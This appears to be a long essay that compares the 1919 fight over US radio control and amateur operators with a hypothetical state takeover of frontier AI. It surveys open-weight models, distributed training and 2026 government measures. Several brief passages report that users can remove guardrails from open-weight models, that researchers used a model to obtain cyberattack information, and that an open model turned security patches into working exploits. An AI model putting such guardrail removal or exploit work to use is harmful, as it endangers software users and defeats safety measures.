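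The British government had also controlled the railways during the war, and it returned them to private companies in 1921. Both countries undid most of their wartime takeovers and went back to something like the arrangements of 1914, which for wireless meant the Post Office in Britain and private companies in the United States. The comparison suggests that Daniels's greatest handicap was needing a new law. He had to win over a committee, two chambers and a President before March, and his opponents could defeat the bill at any of those stages.

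Comparison with Britain cannot establish how much American amateurs achieved, because the two countries differed in too many ways that affected the result. Britain gave wireless to a civilian department that had run telegraphs for decades, and the Marconi company was British, so it raised no fear of foreign control there. British amateurs also had no bill like H.R. 13159 to oppose. State control had already been law for fourteen years, so their failure to end it is weak evidence of the Americans' influence.

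The British case suggests that lawmakers could make room for experimenters inside a state system without a national league to lobby them. The 1904 law directed the Postmaster General to license applicants who could prove that they only wanted to experiment, and to charge them no royalty. Britain had no wireless clubs at that date. British amateurs had limited freedom, though. After the war, officials let them back on the air gradually and usually limited their transmitters to ten watts, a hundredth of what the American law of 1912 allowed.

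### Without the amateurs

H.R. 13159 would almost certainly have failed even if no amateur had written to Washington. Daniels had angered committee members before the hearings began, the companies would still have fought for their property, and the outgoing Congress had too little time left for a disputed bill. The Republicans who controlled the next Congress did not want to revive it.

Amateur letters could have decided the matter only if Daniels had first removed the other obstacles. If he had asked for permanent control of ship-to-shore traffic and left the transoceanic stations in private hands, American Marconi, which had already sold him its coast stations on terms it called fair, might have resisted less. A narrower bill that still left out amateur stations could have gone further, and its main opponents might then have been several thousand families. Daniels showed no interest in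 such a bargain, and as late as July 1919 he was asking for the overseas traffic as well.

Amateurs deserve more credit for the offer of an exemption. The bill's drafters had considered radio schools but not amateurs, and neither the companies nor the manufacturers insisted on an exemption for hobbyists, so the amateurs had to ask for one themselves. Senator Watson's amendments came too early for the blue cards to have had much influence. More likely, the sponsors remembered that Maxim had obtained exemptions from two earlier bills and that amateurs had supplied the Navy with operators. Without organised amateurs, the best an American hobbyist could have expected was something like the British arrangement, a licence to experiment at an official's discretion.

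That exemption never took effect because the bill failed. The 1912 Act, which set the 200-metre limit and let people listen without a licence, remained the law. But the committee's vote did not reopen amateur stations. The President had closed them under his wartime powers, and Daniels, who had just lost in Congress, still decided when they could go back on the air.

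## When did amateurs get back on the air, and on what terms?

Amateurs could listen again from 15 April 1919 and, according to the best evidence, transmit again from 1 October. The defeat of the Navy's bill had not reopened any stations, because Wilson's wartime closure order still stood. The Armistice had stopped the fighting but had not legally ended the war, so the Navy could reopen stations when it chose, with no legal deadline.

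### Listening first

The news got onto the telegraph wires on Saturday 12 April, while Daniels was in Europe and his Assistant Secretary, Franklin D. Roosevelt, was running the department. Commander E. B. Woodworth of Naval Communications set out the terms in a letter of 14 April, which Gernsback printed in his magazine. From 15 April anyone could use a receiver, including schools, radio manufacturers and jewellers, but not stations that regularly took in commercial messages. Everyone who wanted to transmit had to wait until the President proclaimed a state of peace, and would then need a new licence from the Department of Commerce.

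Amateurs came back to much better receivers than the ones they had packed away. J. O. Smith, now traffic manager of the American Radio Relay League, had logged fifteen long-wave stations from his home on Long Island by 1 May, including Rome, Pearl Harbor and the German station at Nauen. He used a vacuum-tube detector and two stages of amplification. QST (June 1919) estimated that an ordinary amateur could now read signals one twenty-fifth as strong as the faintest he could hear in 1917.

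Gernsback presented the April order as the first result of the amateurs' victory over the bill and expected the Navy to allow transmitters again within weeks. Woodworth's letter does not support that connection, since it mentions neither the bill nor the campaign. The restriction on receivers was also the easiest for the Navy to lift, because listeners caused hardly any of the interference it complained about.

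People in the League disagreed about when amateurs could transmit again. On the cover of the June issue, Maxim repeated the Navy's condition that the President must first announce a state of peace. Inside, Smith wrote that the ban would end when the peace treaty had been signed. Germany signed on 28 June 1919, but the Senate rejected the treaty that November and again in March 1920, and Congress did not end the state of war with Germany until July 1921. If the Navy had held to its condition, amateurs would have stayed off the air for nearly two more years.

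### The League starts again

On 29 March, before anyone outside the Navy knew that the listening ban was about to end, Maxim, Tuska, Hebert and eight others met in New York. They gave the $100 needed to print an eight-page bulletin asking amateurs to lend the League money. The directors wanted $7,500, of which $4,700 would buy QST from Tuska and the rest would restart the magazine, rent an office and pay a secretary. Lenders got bonds paying 5 per cent interest, which the League would redeem after two years. The League had raised $2,500 by the time the bulletin went to press.

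Maxim told readers that the Institute of Radio Engineers had once borrowed from its members in the same way. Alfred Goldsmith, the Institute's secretary, wrote to correct him, saying that only the Institute's directors and their friends had lent it money. The League was asking more of its followers, many of them schoolboys, than Maxim had realised. It accepted loans "from a dollar up".

When the Navy lifted its restrictions on receivers, the directors called a second meeting for 16 April and decided to bring QST back at once. They admitted that the news had caught them unprepared. The June issue cost 15 cents and went out only by post, because the staff could not yet manage news-stand sales. Kenneth Warner, who had trained radio operators during the war, became editor and the League's secretary. By October he had stopped advertising the bonds. He told readers that the League had not raised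 the full sum but had enough to run the magazine.

Owning QST helped the League in the fight over transmitting. In December 1918 it could reach amateurs only by posting cards to them, but by the autumn of 1919 it was asking QST's readers every month to write to Congress.

### Daniels writes to Congress

On 11 July 1919 Wilson approved returning private radio stations to their owners on 1 March 1920. This left Daniels less than eight months before American Marconi recovered its transoceanic stations, and he wrote twice to the presiding officers of both chambers of Congress. *Attempts to Establish a United States Government Radio Monopoly* (Howeth, 1963) summarises the letters. The first, of 19 July, enclosed a bill that would let naval stations carry commercial messages.

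The second, of 24 July, was much more ambitious. Daniels asked Congress to study the problems of radio through a committee or special commission. Without waiting for the results, he also wanted Congress to give the Navy monopolies of ship-to-shore radio and of transoceanic and international radio. The President would assign bands of wavelengths to each service. Daniels also proposed that the government help American firms sell radio equipment and build stations abroad, and let them use its patents. This suggests he no longer saw private companies simply as rivals, though he still meant to keep them out of the message business.

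Congress did not act on the second letter. Howeth's summary of it does not mention amateurs, and the omission alarmed the League because an earlier bill had nearly abolished amateurs by leaving them out. On 28 August the Navy sent the Senate Committee on Naval Affairs a tentative bill to replace the 1912 Act. According to the October QST (1919), the bill provided for amateur stations and left licensing with the Department of Commerce.

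The League objected to how rules would be made under the draft. The 1912 Act set the amateurs' wavelength and power limits in the law itself, so only Congress could change them. The draft handed those decisions to a technical committee with one member from each government department. The committee would meet in private, hold no public hearings and change the regulations whenever it saw fit. QST pointed out that the committee could get rid of amateurs without a vote in Congress. In 1917 the League had supported a bill that would have let the President close any station in peacetime. Amateurs had since spent more than two years off the air at one department's discretion, which probably explains why the League now wanted their rights in a statute.

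### Why was the Navy waiting?

While Congress considered these proposals, amateur transmitters stayed shut down. The Navy had planned to let them reopen on 1 August, and the League had already drafted an editorial to celebrate. Then the Navy decided again to wait for the President to proclaim peace. The August issue of QST complained that the Navy was in effect freeing amateurs only once it had lost the power to stop them.

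By September the League suspected that Daniels was holding amateurs back until he could get a new law passed. His letter to Congress, sent about a week before the planned reopening, fit that suspicion. Canada had let its amateurs transmit since May, so the lack of a peace proclamation evidently did not have to keep Americans off the air. Daniels gave no reason. Smith reported that everyone who asked the Navy Department, including senators, was told that the decision was Daniels's alone and that even Roosevelt could not explain it.

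But the suspicion remains unproven, and there are reasons to doubt it. The Navy had tied transmitting to a proclamation of peace in April, three months before Daniels wrote his letters. The ban also applied to technical schools. The Department of Commerce had licensed several of their stations and assigned them call letters, but the Navy would not let them transmit. And keeping thousands of amateurs angry was unlikely to help get a radio bill through Congress. After the ban ended, Warner himself explained it differently. He thought some officials had dismissed amateur radio as child's play and, more importantly, others had feared interference with government and commercial stations.

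### Greene's two resolutions

The League took its complaint to Daniels's old critic William Greene, who now chaired the House Committee on the Merchant Marine and Fisheries. Greene introduced House Resolution 291, which asked Daniels to explain, as far as public safety allowed, why the restrictions were still in place. At the hearings, committee members made clear that they wanted amateurs back on the air soon. When no answer came, Greene introduced House Joint Resolution 217, which directed the Secretary of the Navy to remove the restrictions.

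The Navy gave way before Congress forced it to. The November *QST* (1919) mentions no vote on the joint resolution in its account of Greene's efforts. Word that the ban was over reached Hartford as the *QST* staff were about to mail the October issue, so they telephoned the printer and had him add a sheet to every copy. *Liberty*, a modern history of the League's return to the air, reproduces the text, which began "BAN OFF! THE JOB IS DONE AND THE A.R.R.L. DID IT."

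The order is usually dated 1 October 1919, as in White's *Amateur Radio After World War One (1919-1925)* and a centenary article, *October 1, 1919* (2019). An obituary in the November issue of QST fits that date. Clarence Brown, an amateur and airman from Akron, Ohio, died in a crash on 2 October, a day or two after putting up a station, "planning to be in on the A.R.R.L ...". Continelli's date of November for the reopening is too late, because the November QST was already celebrating it.

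The League has a stronger claim to have got the stations reopened than to have killed the bill. It made a specific request to Congressman Greene, who led the committee that would have to approve any new radio law in the House, and by QST's account the Navy yielded within a month. No peace proclamation had come, so something else had changed the department's mind. But the Navy had nearly reopened the stations in August without any resolution. It would probably have done so eventually, and Greene's pressure most likely determined when.

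### Two hundred metres again

Before going back on the air, an amateur needed a new operator's licence, unless he held an unexpired commercial one. Applicants within fifty miles of a radio inspector were expected to take the examination in person, and those further away could get a lower grade of licence by post. The required speed in Morse code had doubled from five words a minute to ten. In Boston, the inspector let holders of expired licences skip the written paper if they could manage twelve words a minute.

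The station needed a separate licence, and applicants had to describe their equipment. QST warned them to keep the aerial within 120 feet, measured from its far end to the point where the wire entered the ground. A longer aerial naturally works on longer waves, so the inspector could tell from the form that the station would break the 200-metre limit. The department was short of clerks, and inspectors could assign call letters and let a station start before its licence arrived. Radio Service Bulletin's *Amendments to the August 15, 1919 edition of "Radio Laws and Regulations"* records that in April 1920 the department let any amateur who had properly applied begin operating unless told otherwise.

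The 200-metre limit was the same as before the war, but amateurs expected officials to enforce it properly this time. Guy Wilson, a contributor to QST, recalled that amateurs had used almost any wavelength they liked before the war. Even a careful operator could break the rule by accident. A spark transmitter had two tuned circuits, and if he coupled them too closely, the set sent out two waves, one below 200 metres and one above. The longer wave might fall on 600 metres, where ships worked, and he would not know without a wavemeter. Warner told readers that any interference would give the Navy its best argument against amateurs. The Department of Commerce also planned to issue fewer special licences for longer waves than it had before the war, because it expected more traffic from ships and aircraft.

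Few stations were ready. The manager of the League's Atlantic Division heard mostly silence on the first night, and the first list of new call signs, in December, covered only New England.

Amateurs were again under the rules of the 1912 Act, which fixed their limits by law and required no licence for listening. Officials could still restrict them on matters the Act did not settle. In January 1922, after stations had begun broadcasting music and talks to the public, the Department of Commerce "temporarily" barred amateurs from doing the same, and it never lifted the ban.

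The Navy, meanwhile, had started to court amateurs. In August 1919 its Great Lakes station began sending them nightly practice messages, and the League asked for the same in the East. From 5 October the New York station NAH sent a coded bulletin on 1,500 metres at about 9:45 each night, with news about new stations and changed wavelengths. To get the key to the code, an amateur had to write in with his age, military service, receiving speed, transmitter power and club membership, which gave the Navy a register of the future operators it was training.

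### The Radio Corporation of America

Amateurs had no part in deciding who would control long-distance radio. While Daniels was still asking Congress for a naval monopoly, his officers were arranging a private one. Howeth (1963), in *The Navy and the Radio Corporation of America*, traces the plan to the winter after the Armistice, when British Marconi reopened talks with General Electric. Marconi offered just over $3 million for twenty-four Alexanderson alternators and again wanted exclusive use of the machine. Stanford Hooper warned Daniels, and Rear Admiral William Bullard, whom Daniels recalled to run Naval Communications, told him that he did not believe in a government monopoly.

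On 7 and 8 April 1919, a week before the Navy lifted its restrictions on receivers, Bullard and Hooper met General Electric's executives in New York and persuaded them to break off the sale of the company's alternator. General Electric had spent more than $1 million developing the machine and now had no obvious buyer. The officers suggested that it set up an American company to use the alternator instead. A draft agreement in May committed the Navy to urging Congress to give the new company a monopoly of American long-distance radio.

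Daniels, back from Europe, would not sign the agreement. He said he had the authority, but the agreement appeared to create a monopoly and he wanted to consult the Cabinet and Congress first. General Electric went ahead without him, buying British Marconi's shares in American Marconi in September and incorporating the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) on 17 October 1919, about two weeks after amateurs returned to the air.

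RCA took over American Marconi's patents, staff and high-power stations. Edward Nally, who had fought Daniels's bills for two years, became its president. The company's rules barred foreigners from serving as directors or officers and limited their votes to 20 per cent of the stock, similar to the safeguards in the 1917 bill. Bullard attended board meetings on the government's behalf. Howeth considers that RCA had a virtual monopoly of long-distance communication between fixed stations in the United States because General Electric gave it the use of the alternator. A competitor would have faced RCA's patents instead of the Navy's refusal to license it.

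RCA also inherited American Marconi's National Amateur Wireless Association. The association's acting president thought that through it the company "can dominate the amateur field". But RCA found home entertainment more promising and let the association disband within a few years. The League kept growing. When Taussig (1922) interviewed Maxim for *What the Amateur Has Done in Radio*, it claimed 10,000 members and said they relayed about 30,000 messages a month for free.

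## Could hobbyists run or build advanced AI if a state took control of it?

Hobbyists could keep running and adapting AI models they had already downloaded, but they could not currently train a new model to match the best. The radio amateurs of 1917 were better placed, because an amateur could build a whole station at home, often for less than a hundred dollars, and only the law kept him off the air. People who work on AI at home depend on companies for their chips, most of their models and often computers rented by the hour, so what they could still do after a takeover would depend on what the state took over.

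### Four ways to take control

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, is a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. Training adjusts those numbers over enormous amounts of text until the model predicts the text well. A state that wanted to control frontier AI, the most capable general models of the day, could target the organisations that train these models, the permission to train them, or the machines.

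A state could buy or seize the laboratories, as the Navy bought American Marconi's coast stations in 1918. It would then own the best models, including their previously private weights, and employ the people who made them. It could instead concentrate researchers, chips and money in a single government project and allow frontier work nowhere else. Daniels wanted a similar arrangement for radio, with the Navy as the sole operator of commercial traffic. Exclusive licensing would leave the companies private but let only chosen ones train models above a certain size. Such a rule could exempt small operators, as Senator Watson's amendments would have exempted amateurs, or its drafters could overlook them, as the radio bill's drafters overlooked amateurs.

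A state's remaining option is to control the chips and data centres. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised processors, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), connected by very fast cables in large buildings. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) calls this an attractive means of control for governments, because the sites are easy to detect and only a few organisations own them.

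A state that took over OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta would hold at most about half of the world's AI computing capacity. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the first three together used 20 to 30 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025. The Google and Meta laboratories used very roughly another 15 per cent. The remaining capacity would stay with cloud companies, other businesses and other countries.

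### Who the amateurs are now

The largest group of AI hobbyists is probably the people who download open-weight models, whose trained parameters are available to anyone, and run them on their own computers. They resemble the radio listeners of 1917 more than the amateurs who transmitted, since they use what somebody else has produced. Volunteer developers also adjust published models, share the results and write software that lets others use them. Neither group needs a licence, so their numbers are as uncertain as those of the people who only listened to radio before the First World War.

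Distributed-training groups most resemble the relay leagues, because they join computers in many places over the internet to train one model. But companies run the best-known ones, including Pluralis Research, Nous Research, Covenant AI, Macrocosmos and Prime Intellect. In June 2026, Prime Intellect joined a coalition that the chipmaker Nvidia had organised to develop open models.

Many of the people who contribute computers are not amateurs either. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run that was open to anyone and used a blockchain to reward participants for useful work. Each participant was expected to bring at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. In *Orion-100B*, a report for the rival firm Macrocosmos, Cruz estimates that this equipment costs about $50 an hour and says almost no one can join on such terms. Cruz was promoting a cheaper method, but the price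 alone rules out most hobbyists.

Pluralis came much closer to an amateur effort. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that 330 contributing machines, most with consumer GPUs, trained Pluralis's model over home and office connections for forty days.

### Running a model

Running a model means loading its weights into a computer's memory and using them to produce answers. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The Chinese company Moonshot released its open-weight model Kimi K2.6 in April, and it scored 151.6. OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 came out three days later and scored 158.2.

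The gap was wider on some kinds of work. The British government's AI Security Institute measured cyber skills in July, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed like closed models released four to seven months before them. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, gives a figure of six to seven months for the later GLM-5.3, published on 16 October. It also reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

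British and American government testers then examined Kimi K3, Moonshot's newer model. It was the strongest open-weight model they had seen at attacking software, according to the news site The Decoder, but it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin and could not complete the hardest exploits.

These measurements may also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones whose questions developers have not seen. It suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would raise Epoch's estimate from four months to nearly eight. It also describes a bias in the other direction. Private testers often use outside hosting services to protect their questions, and a poorly configured service can make an open model look worse than it is. Most of this evidence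 fits a lag of about half a year, somewhat less on general tests and perhaps more on hard cyber work.

Models half a year old are still useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an article for the chip-industry analysts SemiAnalysis, judged GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and other multi-step tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. In late October, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update.

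Most of the strongest open models, however, do not fit on a home computer. Qwen3-235B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2025, has 235 billion parameters. At four bits per parameter, the weights alone take up about 118 gigabytes, while a high-end home graphics card has 24 or 32. A hobbyist could instead rent two older A100 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each for $2.50 an hour, based on Cruz's price of $1.25 for one. A model the size of Google's Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, needs only about 16 gigabytes and fits on one good card.

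In August 2025 Epoch found that models small enough to run on consumer GPUs matched the best models from a year or less earlier. A hobbyist running models at home is therefore further behind than the four-month average suggests. Renting computing power can narrow the gap, but the hobbyist then depends on somebody else's data centre.

Companies, not hobbyists, made the models at the top of the open-weight rankings. The leaders in Epoch's table come from Moonshot, Z.ai (maker of the GLM models), DeepSeek and Alibaba, and OpenAI and Google have also published weights. The four-month lag therefore depends on companies continuing to publish. If they all stopped on the day of a takeover and the frontier kept moving at the same pace, the lag would be sixteen months a year later. An American takeover could not by itself stop the Chinese companies from publishing, but the Chinese government could.

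### Changing a model

Fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on selected examples, takes much less computing than training it from scratch. Lidin and colleagues trained Covenant-72B on about 1.1 trillion tokens (the words and fragments of words that a model processes), then fine-tuned it into a chat assistant on 14.8 billion, about one seventy-fourth as many. The assistant scored 64.7 per cent on a test of following instructions, against 40.7 for the chat version of Meta's Llama 2, an older model of nearly the same size. On school mathematics problems it scored 63.9, well below the 79.0 of K2-Chat, another model of similar size, which was trained in a data centre.

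Small organisations have done this kind of work over the internet. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect improved the reasoning of an existing 32-billion-parameter model using more than 800 scattered machines, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). It used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. This method suits scattered machines because most of the work is producing the attempts, which machines can do separately. The machines producing attempts used four times as much computing power as those updating the model.

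Nous Research trained its 36-billion-parameter model Hermes 4.3 over the internet on its own network, Psyche. The company's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* calls the result a sign that the network can train models for real use. The company also released a centrally trained version so that others could compare the two.

People can also improve a model without all training it at the same time. dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I* describes a seventy-day competition held in the summer of 2026. Contestants trained their own versions of the current best model, and a challenger replaced it only if it made measurably fewer errors in predicting text. The organisers held 2,163 contests, and the challenger won 203. The final model had only 10 billion parameters, so the competition shows that strangers can build on each other's work, but not that they can do so near the frontier.

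A company that publishes a model's weights also gives up control over how people change them. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can adapt such models to their needs and remove their guardrails, the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. A state that took over the company would not be able to control those changes either.

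Fine-tuning, however, mostly draws out or redirects what a model learned in its original training, so it will not bring last year's model up to the level of this year's. Some developers get further through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The Decoder's article on Kimi K3 suggests that distillation may explain why the model trailed on cyber tasks. If open-weight developers rely on closed American models in this way, a state that withdrew those models from the public would also slow open-weight development.

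### Training over the internet

Training a large model normally requires GPUs to exchange corrections after every step, and home internet connections are far too slow for that. Epoch estimated that volunteers with upload speeds of 60 megabits a second would need about 5,000 years to train a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, this way. Each of the roughly 235,000 exchanges would take about eight days.

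The groups get round this by exchanging less data, less often. In the Covenant run, each participant kept a full copy of the model and trained it alone for thirty steps, which took about twenty minutes. Its computer then calculated how far each parameter had moved. It sent only the 64 largest changes from each block of 4,096, using 2 bits for the size of each change and 12 for its position. That reduced each block from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of about 146. The computer kept a record of what it had left out and added most of it to the next round. The exchange took about 70 seconds, so the GPUs were training about 94.5 per cent of the time.

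Because strangers could join, the organisers also had to check their work. A program called a validator tested whether each contribution improved the model's text predictions and penalised participants who seemed to be copying. It used at most twenty contributions per round, and at least seventy participants contributed over the whole run.

This method would require each hobbyist to have equipment that can hold the entire model. Pluralis instead divided its model into seven consecutive stages, and each contributor's GPU held only one. The machines passed partial results, compressed about a hundredfold, from stage to stage, much as the League's stations relayed messages. Machines joined the run 669 times and left it 607 times, yet Avraham and colleagues report that the run was 63 per cent as efficient as training on H100s, a type of GPU built for data centres.

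Macrocosmos used a similar method on a 100-billion-parameter model, the largest anyone had tried to train this way. But it rented all 48 GPUs, in five American data centres, and stopped after two days to save money. Cruz describes the run as a test of whether the system worked.

Covenant-72B is the best evidence of the quality these methods can reach. Before fine-tuning, it scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. That was slightly above the 65.6 per cent of Llama 2, a 2023 model that Meta trained in a data centre on almost twice as many tokens. In his newsletter *ImportAI 449* (2026), the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark judged Covenant-72B a standard model that people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024 but that was a bit old-fashioned by 2026.

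### The compute gap

Researchers compare training runs by how many arithmetic operations they use, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common estimate is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, because for each token the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out corrections to the parameters. Epoch's figure of 6 × 10²² FLOP for INTELLECT-1, an earlier Prime Intellect model with 10 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, matches this estimate.

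Applied to Covenant-72B, which Lidin and colleagues call the largest run of its kind, the rule gives:

6 × (72 × 10⁹ parameters) × (1.1 × 10¹² tokens) ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP

In a summary from July 2026, Epoch AI put the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP:

(5 × 10²⁶) ÷ (4.8 × 10²³) ≈ 1,050

The frontier run therefore used about a thousand times as much computing as the largest documented run over the internet. The table gives the same comparison for the other runs. The sizes of INTELLECT-1 and Consilience, a Nous model, come from Lidin and colleagues.

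| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Who supplied the computers | Training compute (FLOP) | Grok 4's estimate as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | approved participants, up to 112 H100s | 6 × 10²² | 8,300 |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | approved participants | 2.9 × 10²³ | 1,700 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | anyone with eight B200s | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1,050 |
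| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | the company, 48 rented A100s | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | 760,000 |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 330 machines, mostly with consumer GPUs | 2.6 × 10²² | 19,000 |

The comparison is rough, partly because Epoch marks its Grok 4 estimate as speculative. Epoch's December 2025 survey put the largest internet runs of that year at up to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, a little more than the rule gives for Covenant-72B. Using that figure would make the ratio about 830. Developers may also have trained larger models since Grok 4 without publishing enough for Epoch to estimate their size.

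The Covenant run's published settings imply that it needed about eighty days, with an average of 17 participants and 21-minute rounds that each covered about 200 million tokens. A participant who stayed throughout would have spent nearly $100,000 at Cruz's price. Grok 4 took about a thousand times as much computing, which the same group would need more than two centuries to do. Epoch gives a much higher speed for Templar, Covenant AI's network, but even at that speed the job would take almost eighteen years.

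Matching a frontier model some months later may take far less computing power than training the original did. By Epoch's estimates, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a ninetieth of Grok 4's total. It scored 148.2 on the Capabilities Index half a year after Grok 4 scored 147.4, a difference well within the margin of error. A volunteer project may therefore need twelve times the computing of the Covenant run instead of a thousand times, but it would struggle to assemble the skilled staff and data that Moonshot had.

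### Could the gap narrow?

Epoch's survey contains the best case for the distributed groups. The groups' largest runs had grown about 600,000-fold since 2020, or roughly twenty times a year, while frontier training was growing about five times a year. If both trends continued, the groups would catch up in five and a half years, around the middle of 2031. Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms* argues that there is no fundamental technical obstacle. Pluralis has a commercial interest in the idea, but Epoch, which does not, also thinks that frontier-scale training over the internet is probably feasible. It estimates that better compression alone could have let INTELLECT-1's method handle a model eight times larger and a run with 64 times more computing.

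Epoch notes that spreading training from one participant to eight wastes about a third of the computing, because copies of the model trained separately drift apart. If that loss kept growing at the same rate, ten thousand participants would need about six times as much computing as a data centre to reach the same result.

The supply of computing power is a more serious limit. The largest volunteer computing project has been Folding@home, which used people's own computers to simulate proteins. At its peak speed it could have done about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a hundred days, which is what Epoch estimates it took to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Epoch also makes a more hopeful comparison with Bitcoin, whose machines are worth about $30 billion. That much money would buy a data centre able to train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, several times Grok 4's total. But people run Bitcoin machines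 for profit, so going beyond the scale of GPT-4 would probably take a paid industry rather than volunteers.

Growth in 2026 has also been slower than the trend. Twentyfold growth from Epoch's top figure for 2025 would mean a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2026. Covenant-72B, published in March, was no larger than that 2025 figure, and the Macrocosmos and Pluralis runs that followed were smaller still. These groups were testing new methods, not trying to set computing records, so a larger run could still appear. Epoch concluded in December 2025 that the groups were unlikely to match the frontier this decade, though they might produce open models that trail it by less than the raw computing gap implies.

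Its projection also assumed that nobody would interfere. The pool of idle chips the groups hope to use is large, since the biggest data centre holds less than 2 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. But most of those chips belong to companies that a state could regulate.

### What a state could cut off, and what it could not recall

A state that owned the laboratories could stop them from publishing new weights and close public access to their models. Hobbyists would immediately lose the best systems, because they use them over the internet and have no copies. If the state controlled data centres, hobbyists could no longer rent the computers that many of them need for the larger open models. Control of chip sales would affect them more slowly, because they could keep using their hardware until it wore out or became too small for new models.

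Training groups would be easier to stop than people running models at home. They are companies with names and offices, and their networks rely on a few central services. Covenant's participants exchanged data through the storage service of one American company, Cloudflare, and a validator chose whose work to use. In the Pluralis run, one company service decided which machines could join, and others saved copies of the model as it trained. By design, no contributor had the whole model, so if those services had closed, people who had lent their GPUs for weeks would have held only fragments.

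Model weights already on people's computers are much harder to take back. Covenant AI published its finished model and several intermediate versions under a licence that lets anyone copy and change them, and Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba have released far stronger ones. A government could ban the use of such models, which would probably deter businesses and many hobbyists. But it could not collect every copy, just as Daniels did not collect every coil and condenser in 1917. It could not take back the methods either, because Lidin, Avraham and their colleagues have described theirs in public and Pluralis has published its code.

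The AI systems people kept would slowly fall behind whatever the state was building. Radio amateurs came back to better receivers in 1919, but hobbyists shut out of frontier AI would get similar improvements only if the state or a foreign company chose to publish them.

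## Could hobbyists stop such a takeover politically?

Hobbyists on their own probably could not stop a state from taking over frontier AI. They would have a better chance of winning an exemption for small models, as Hiram Percy Maxim won exemptions for amateur stations, but it would help them less than Maxim's exemptions helped radio amateurs. Their chances would also depend heavily on whether the government needed a new law. Wilson closed the radio stations without one, but Daniels needed one to keep them after the war.

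### What governments had done by December 2026

By early December 2026 the United States had forced a frontier laboratory to withdraw its best models, though no Western government had taken one over. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to customers worldwide. Researchers at Amazon used it to get information about carrying out a cyberattack, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. On 12 June the government barred all foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from using Fable 5 or the more powerful Claude Mythos 5.

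Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., contained no details of the security concern and covered the company's own foreign employees. To ensure compliance, Anthropic shut off both models for everyone. The government lifted the order eighteen days later, after the company had added safeguards. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known American use of export-control powers of this kind. Congress did not vote on it, so opponents had no bill to lobby their congressmen about.

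The Pentagon had put a different kind of pressure on Anthropic in February. After Anthropic refused to supply a model without the guardrails that prevent its use for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply-chain risk", which stopped the Defense Department and its partners from using its products.

Most other federal measures were voluntary on paper. In June Trump signed an executive order that let companies give the government access to their most advanced models for up to thirty days before release (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Officials finished the testing rules in August but had still not published them in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Companies may have had less choice than the order implied, since *Fable's Return and Fallout* calls the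 government's preview of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models mandatory.

On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company promised to monitor its models, set up a team to check that the monitoring worked, hire an outside evaluator and have an independent board committee supervise the results. The accord appoints no government auditor and sets no common testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). On 3 December the signatories agreed to have the internal teams and outside auditors in place by the end of the year and minimum standards by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on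 Thursday*, 2026).

Trump also created a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). It must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027. Clayton says the group is considering making companies report incidents (MeriTalk, 2026, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*). The Justice Department announced a separate task force in November, but its main job is to coordinate the department's own AI cases (National Law Review, 2026, *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*).

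The Force plans to consult consumers, public-interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The list doesn't include hobbyists, though they might get a hearing through one of the public-interest groups. Representative Roberts's proposed radio board of 1909 also left out amateurs.

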